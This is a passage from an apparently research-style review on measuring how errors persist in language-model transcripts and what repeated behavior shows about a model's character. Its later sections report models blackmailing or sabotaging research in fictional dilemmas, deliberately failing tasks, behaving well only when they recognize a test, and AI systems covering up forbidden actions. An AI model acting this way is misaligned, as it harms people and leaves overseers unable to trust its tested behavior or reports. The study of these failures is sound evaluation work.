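Drifting urns are harder to rule out. If an agent passes through easy and hard stretches that last several turns, its errors will cluster, and 0011 will be more common than 0101. The last two rows of the table won't show this, because under random drift, a hard stretch is as likely to come early as late.

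Chamberlain's *Panel Data* suggests using a variable other than the outcomes that changes from period to period. For example, a researcher could randomly give some transcripts a harder question on turn 1 and give all of them the same question on turn 2. If the harder question raises errors on turn 1 but not on turn 2, there is no sign that one error causes the next. If errors rise on turn 2 as well, the earlier errors may be responsible, or the harder question may have left longer and more confusing text in the context.

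### Editing the history

Experiments on language models can show more directly whether one error causes the next. A researcher can replace a model's earlier answers with right or wrong ones, keep the model and the next question the same, and compare the results. This can't be done with people, because nobody can give the same person one past with a spell of unemployment and another without. Since the experiment holds the model's tendency and the question's difficulty constant, the researcher doesn't need the logistic equation or rare sequences.

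Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated new errors from inherited ones in a simple arithmetic task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model had properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise, a single slip could have made every later turn count as an error.

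Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but their per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on. Either the growing context or the errors in it could explain the decline. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Most models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors, which shows the effect of length. They did even worse when a history of the same length contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from the same training that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

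Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. The largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, so size did not remove self-conditioning.

Reasoning did stop earlier errors from causing later ones in this task. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their previous answers. Prompting other models to work step by step did not remove the effect.

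Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on older turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context and introduced new mistakes.

The experiment shows that errors in the context can cause more errors. It doesn't show how much of the clustering in ordinary transcripts earlier errors cause, because a good model rarely produces a history as bad as the worst artificial ones. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. That evidence is much weaker, since an agent that keeps repeating a failed action may be stuck because of its first mistake or may never have been able to do the task. Reading the transcript can't rule out either explanation, but replaying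 it with the first mistake corrected could.

### Copying a wrong answer

The arithmetic task used a new sum in every turn. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) instead repeated the same question. The researchers wrote conversations in which the model had already answered the question wrongly one or more times, with no correction from the user, and then asked it again. The table gives the average accuracy of three small models on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

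| Model | No wrong answers in context | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 49% |

Larger models differed widely. On 43 problems about shapes, two earlier wrong answers lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 46% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65% to 38%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 85% to 79%. The size of γ therefore depends on the model, and a single estimate for all models would hide these differences.

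Gemini lost 27 points even though it could reason before answering. This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen3, because a wrong answer to the same question gives the model something to copy. A reasoning model that isn't affected by earlier mistakes when doing a new sum may still copy an earlier answer when asked the same question again.

Copying was common in the small models. On difficult science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random from the three incorrect options. If a model had ignored this answer, a third of its errors would have matched it by chance. Depending on the model, 45% to 87% of errors matched it after two copies, and 75% to 99% after ten. After ten copies, Gemma 2 9B chose the same option in all 50 samples of each question.

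Someone who saw only those 50 samples might conclude that Gemma had a firm false belief, even though the researchers had chosen the answer at random. Testing whether an error reflects a stable disposition of the model requires a fresh context each time, as with Tran's repeated trivia questions. The models also became more consistent when Nam and colleagues put the right answer in the context, so a lucky first answer can make a model look more reliable than it is.

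The coding results are harder to generalize. Five earlier mistakes lowered accuracy by 36% on average relative to a clean context, but Nam and colleagues used only problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. Each model is weak or erratic on those problems, so the effect could be smaller on ones it normally solves.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to mistakes that models make themselves. When the three small models made two or three attempts in a row, with their real earlier answers in the context, their accuracy was higher than after one attempt. But unlike the inserted answers, those earlier answers were sometimes right, and the figures may count a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. This improvement therefore doesn't show that a model's own mistakes are harmless, but we also can't assume that the drop after inserted mistakes would be the same in ordinary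 conversations.

Training can change the effect. Nam and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on conversations that contained deliberate mistakes. The model then scored 34% on the science questions with three wrong answers in the context, compared with 4% after the same kind of training without mistakes. The gains didn't always carry over to a model's own repeated attempts.

### Counting errors in one transcript

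An evaluation that adds up every error in a transcript can count one mistake many times. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number the records as it went. Around step 100, Serval edited one of the model's own lines to make the number 10 too high. In all 20 transcripts, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct number came before every message, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

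In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, and the model wrote the wrong number on 5,072 of 8,000 lines (63%) from only 20 transcripts. A line that adds one to an already wrong number contains no new mistake, so to measure how often the model miscounts, it is better to compare each line with the one before, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. The total of wrong lines is still useful for estimating how much of the ledger a user would have to correct.

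Another approach is to count only the first error in each transcript, which can't be the result of an earlier one, and divide by the number of steps the model took up to that point. However, heterogeneity affects this measure too. With the easy and hard tasks from before, the error rate is 30% on the first step but 24% on the second among transcripts with no error so far. The rate falls because more of the hard tasks have already had an error and dropped out, not because the agent has improved.

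Serval checked whether late errors depended on earlier ones by looking at steps with no previous error of any kind. One of the model's tasks was to spot records it had seen before. Among these steps, its error rate on that task rose from 3 in 2,682 before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards on one computer, and it rose similarly on another. Earlier errors therefore can't explain the whole increase. However, the numbers are small, and some of the late records were harder to spot because they had first appeared further back.

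State dependence also makes a measured error rate less precise than it would be if steps were independent. Suppose agent A makes an error on 10% of steps, whatever happened before. Agent B makes an error on 2% of steps after a correct one and 82% of steps after an error. Over a long task, both have an error rate of about 10%, but B's errors come in runs that last five or six steps on average. The variance of B's measured rate is about nine times A's for the same number of steps, so 1,000 steps from B give about as much information as 111 independent ones. Clustering the results by transcript, as Serval does, accounts for this dependence.

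The two agents also need different remedies. Correcting every error as soon as it occurs, so that each step follows a correct one, would leave A's rate of new errors at 10% but lower B's to 2%. B's tendency to keep making errors after a mistake is still a disposition, but it appears only when the context contains an error. Testing B only on fresh questions would show a 2% error rate and miss that disposition.

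## What persistence supports in claims about a model's character

If a model praises the same weak business plan in 100 out of 100 runs, it has a tendency to praise that plan. Calling the model sycophantic is a much broader claim, and saying that it is trying to please people is broader still.

### From a repeated answer to a goal

The table lists five claims about this model, from the weakest to the strongest.

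| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurs | It praised this plan again | A few runs in fresh contexts |
| The model has a tendency under these conditions | It praises this plan, with this prompt, at least 97% of the time | Enough runs to estimate the rate |
| The tendency extends to new situations | It also praises weak essays, code and songs | New tasks, wordings and formats, chosen in advance |
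| The tendency belongs to a trait | It is sycophantic | Other behaviors that the trait predicts, which rise and fall together |
| The behavior serves a goal | It is trying to please the user | A change in behavior when praise stops pleasing |

Rerunning the prompt can show that the error recurs and how often. It provides no evidence about essays or songs, because the task never changed.

Claiming that a model has a trait requires evidence that several of its behaviors are related. If models that overpraise weak work also tend to abandon correct answers when users object, and training that reduces one habit also reduces the other, then a common trait is a reasonable explanation. If the two habits are unrelated, "sycophancy" is just a label for both.

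To support a claim that a model has a particular goal, researchers need to observe it in a situation where its usual behavior no longer serves that goal. Suppose a user shares a plan, and it is clear from the conversation that they enjoy harsh criticism and find praise insulting. A model with a habit of praising will praise the plan anyway, while a model that is trying to please will criticize it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, models took unsanctioned actions about as often whether or not the actions would work, so a high rate of such actions would be weak evidence of a goal.

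Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, also argues that stronger psychological claims about language models need more evidence. Lin adopts a condition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues that a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may agree with "I worry about the future" every time without having any anxiety to measure. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. In one of Lin's examples, GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, but many of these reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

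### A wrong sum and a kind review

An error that extends to new situations may not be evidence about a model's character, because the model may be unable to do better. Suppose one model always gets long sums wrong when it answers without reasoning or tools, and another always tells amateur poets that their mediocre work is excellent. Both errors extend to new cases, but the first may reflect only a lack of ability.

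A researcher can tell inability from inclination by changing the instructions without making the task any easier. Suppose one model repeatedly gets a sum wrong, and another repeatedly leaves faults out of its review of a poem. If the prompt stresses that only a correct answer is useful, the first model still gets the sum wrong, though a calculator would correct it. If the prompt explains that the poet wants to fix every fault before entering a competition, the second model lists the faults, which shows that it could already find them.

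The researcher should include good poems too, because a model that can't judge poetry might respond to the new prompt by criticizing everything. A model might also fail sums on purpose, for example if its prompt mentions that high scorers will face restrictions. Asking it to try harder might not reveal this. If a little training on a few other sums made it accurate on all of them, it could probably do them already.

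### The person and the situation

Psychologists have long argued about when repeated behavior justifies inferring a trait. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that personality scores rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. He concluded that psychologists relied too much on broad traits and paid too little attention to situations.

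Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single action, like a single test question, is too noisy to be informative on its own, and that averages over many occasions are much more predictable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single actions in two situations have a correlation of 0.2, averages over two sets of 16 situations have a correlation of 0.8.

That gain requires 16 different situations. Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging the same behavior over many days shows only that it is stable over time, not that it carries over to other settings. The same objection applies to rerunning a language model on one prompt.

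*Latent state-trait theory*, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, puts both kinds of consistency into one equation:

result = trait + effect of the situation on this person + measurement error

For language models, the trait is the model effect from the five-part equation, and the middle term is a model-by-situation interaction. Suppose flattery scores for a large group of models have a trait variance of 0.02, an interaction variance of 0.06 and run noise of 0.12. If each model runs 20 times in one situation, the models' averages will correlate at 0.93 with their averages over 20 more runs of that situation, but at only 0.23 with their averages over 20 runs of a different one. If each model instead runs once in each of 20 situations, the averages will correlate at 0.69 with those from 20 other situations.

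The theory suits models better than people in one respect. A person who answers a question twice may remember the first answer, but a model can be run again in a fresh context, so researchers can separate the effect of the situation from noise. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, couldn't do this with the people they studied. They scored three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users on 26 psychological scales and found that 26% to 28% of the variance was between users. They attribute the other 72% to 74% to context, but it also includes measurement error. Error may account for most of it, since their two scoring methods correlated at an average of only 0.06 on the same scale.

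William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states. Extraverts and introverts are both sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but extraverts are talkative more often. Fleeson found that people's behavior varied widely over a few weeks, but each person's average stayed much the same from one week to the next.

A distribution of behavior across situations also seems the best way to describe a model's character, but that distribution depends on where the situations come from. A person's situations come from that person's life, whereas the same model may answer a bank's customers and play a villain in a game on the same day. One line in the prompt can also shift the whole distribution.

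A persona can also make a model behave consistently. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that simulated people with fixed written personas behaved almost the same in every situation, much more consistently than real people. If a model stays polite across a hundred tasks under one system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the politeness may come from that prompt.

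### Do self-descriptions predict behavior?

A personality questionnaire would be an easy way to measure a model's traits if the model's answers predicted its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in three stages, starting with how training changes the answers. They compared six small *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. All 12 models completed one questionnaire on five personality traits and another on self-regulation. Each model answered every statement 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

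Han and colleagues compared the two groups using a logistic regression with random effects for the model, the prompt and the temperature. The trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. A one-standard-deviation rise in openness multiplied the odds that the answers came from a trained model by about 4.4, with the other scores held constant. This coefficient doesn't measure the gap between the groups, although Han and colleagues describe it as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Some of the apparent rise in openness could be response bias, because agreement raises the score on eight of the questionnaire's ten openness statements.

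Training also made the answers more stable on every scale except agreeableness. Han and colleagues report that variability fell by 40% for the personality traits and 45% for self-regulation, though their chart's caption gives 60% to 66%. They don't show how much of the drop came from prompts, temperatures or run noise. The trained models' scores also correlated more as people's do: self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

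Twelve instruction-trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the answers used to measure traits may contain some information about behavior. But only 52% of the significant links were in the direction that studies of people would predict, and chance would give 50%, so the answers don't contain the same information they would for a person.

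The results for individual models are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, Han and colleagues related changes in its self-description across prompts, temperatures and runs to changes in its behavior. If a model always describes itself as very agreeable and always gives in to the user, neither measure varies, so the regression cannot detect a relationship between them, even though the self-description is accurate. The analysis removes the stable disposition, just as economists subtract constants from their panels, and keeps mostly noise.

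The third stage avoids this problem because the researchers used persona prompts to change the models' self-descriptions. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. Telling them to be self-regulated raised their self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

Comparing models can also show whether stable self-descriptions match stable behavior. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. They ran everything five times with different random seeds.

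Most models answered reworded statements about as consistently as people did, but many changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its answer on only 19% of the sexism statements. Scores on different questionnaires were related as they are in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47.

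The scores did not predict behavior in the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm", which studies link to worse hiring decisions. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sexism trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. A low score may then reflect a stable disposition to reject sexist statements that doesn't extend to writing letters.

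Seventeen models are a small sample, and many came from the same few families. A correlation must reach about 0.5 to be clearly different from zero, so the estimates are imprecise for both the expected links between questionnaires and the weak links with behavior.

The choice of tasks also matters, since a reference letter might be a poor measure of sexism even for people. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only the 11 tasks on which people's decisions correlated with their self-descriptions. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.54, in line with Mischel's complaint. For each of 14 models, they then measured the gap between self-description and behavior as the average squared difference between the two scores across five traits.

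The gap was 0.445 for people. Among the larger Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.234 with 8 billion parameters to 0.849 with 32 billion and 1.541 with 235 billion. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion, had a gap of 0.189, mainly because both its scores stayed near the middle of the scale. Run noise also adds to the gap, because Yang and colleagues squared the differences in each run before averaging them. A large gap can also be a stable disposition. If a model always describes itself as calm and always makes anxious choices, its behavior is predictable, but its self-description isn't a good guide to it.

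### How far trained character extends

Developers who train a model to have a particular character need to know whether its good behavior in training carries over to situations the training didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained experimental versions of older Claude models on different kinds of text, then compared how the models behaved in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

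Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with the AI behaving well, lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. However, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit.

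Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better than training on test-like examples. It achieved the same improvement on the dilemmas with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and it also improved the audit results. What the model learned from giving advice carried over to how it acted.

Anthropic had already released a model with the narrower training, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Repeating the blackmail test would have shown a very stable tendency to behave well without revealing how narrow that tendency was.

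Other training texts had broad effects too. Training on a mixture of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

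Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models fine-tuned on the same alignment examples could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. Such models might behave alike in every situation the examples cover and differ elsewhere.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that training can generalize. In the study, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

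Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because researchers can only check the situations they think of. Chen and colleagues worked on failures that public benchmarks already measured, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

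### Does the character belong to the model?

Some researchers treat traits as measurable properties of a model that training can pass on or strengthen. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The model had learned from answers written by an earlier "teacher" model, and these two traits came largely from the teacher. Removing some sets of prompts from the training data didn't remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common.

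These researchers treat a trait as a behavior with a measurable rate, so they don't need questionnaires or a theory of personality. They can test explanations for a trait by changing the training. Their evidence is strongest for specific behaviors, such as getting the date wrong. Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings suggest broader traits, since a model's peculiarities on one scale helped predict those on others.

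Han and colleagues argue instead that models lack stable goals and motivations, and that current alignment methods shape outputs rather than dispositions. Under this report's definition, a reliable change in outputs is a change in disposition, so the disagreement is about how far the change extends. Their results and those of Jung and colleagues are good evidence against inferring a broad trait from a questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues' finding that most differences between models on such questionnaires come from response bias is further evidence against it. These findings do not rule out traits that show in behavior.

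A third view is that the traits belong to a character that the model plays. Engels and Nanda mention the *persona selection model*, in which training determines what sort of assistant the model portrays. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this when they changed the AI's name in the research sabotage test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often as "Claude" and much more often under other names, so its safety training was evidently tied partly to the character. After constitution training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still did so.

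Jung and colleagues also ask whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population of possible personas. They treat it as an individual because researchers usually apply these tests that way. This is reasonable for a product with a fixed system prompt, since the persona is part of what users interact with. But a claim about the model itself needs results from many personas, including unpleasant ones. The variance between personas shows how much an operator could change the model's behavior, and the average shows what remains when the persona changes.

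### Perfect behavior in tests

A model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them and still misbehave in real use. Suppose such a model never misbehaves in tests but does in 5% of similar situations in real use. After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the usual calculation would put its rate of misbehavior below 0.03%. That bound is correct for tests, but the rate in real use is more than 160 times higher.

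Every result comes from a test, so the effect of being tested becomes part of the model's constant. More runs, questions or checkpoints can't separate that effect from the rest of the constant.

Imperfect recognition could also be misleading. If the model fails to recognize 5% of the tests, it will misbehave in 0.25% of runs. One failure in 400 runs of the same test looks like noise, although it happens only when the model doesn't recognize the test.

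Tests can be unrepresentative even if the model never recognizes them as tests, as the narrow training of Sonnet 4.5 shows. They can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science-fiction AI might. Claude might not behave the same way in a real office.

Researchers can look for the effect of test recognition by varying only how realistic a test is. Kaplan compared more and less test-like questions, but all of them were fairly easy to recognize as tests. Researchers can also alter the model's activations so that it no longer represents the situation as a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, in which simple changes of this kind worked better than complex methods.

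Reading the model's written reasoning helps only if the model mentions the test in it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model like this could recognize a test without writing that down. Records of real use provide a more direct comparison. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators can replay the circumstances of such a case many times, then remove one detail at a time to find which ones the behavior depends on.
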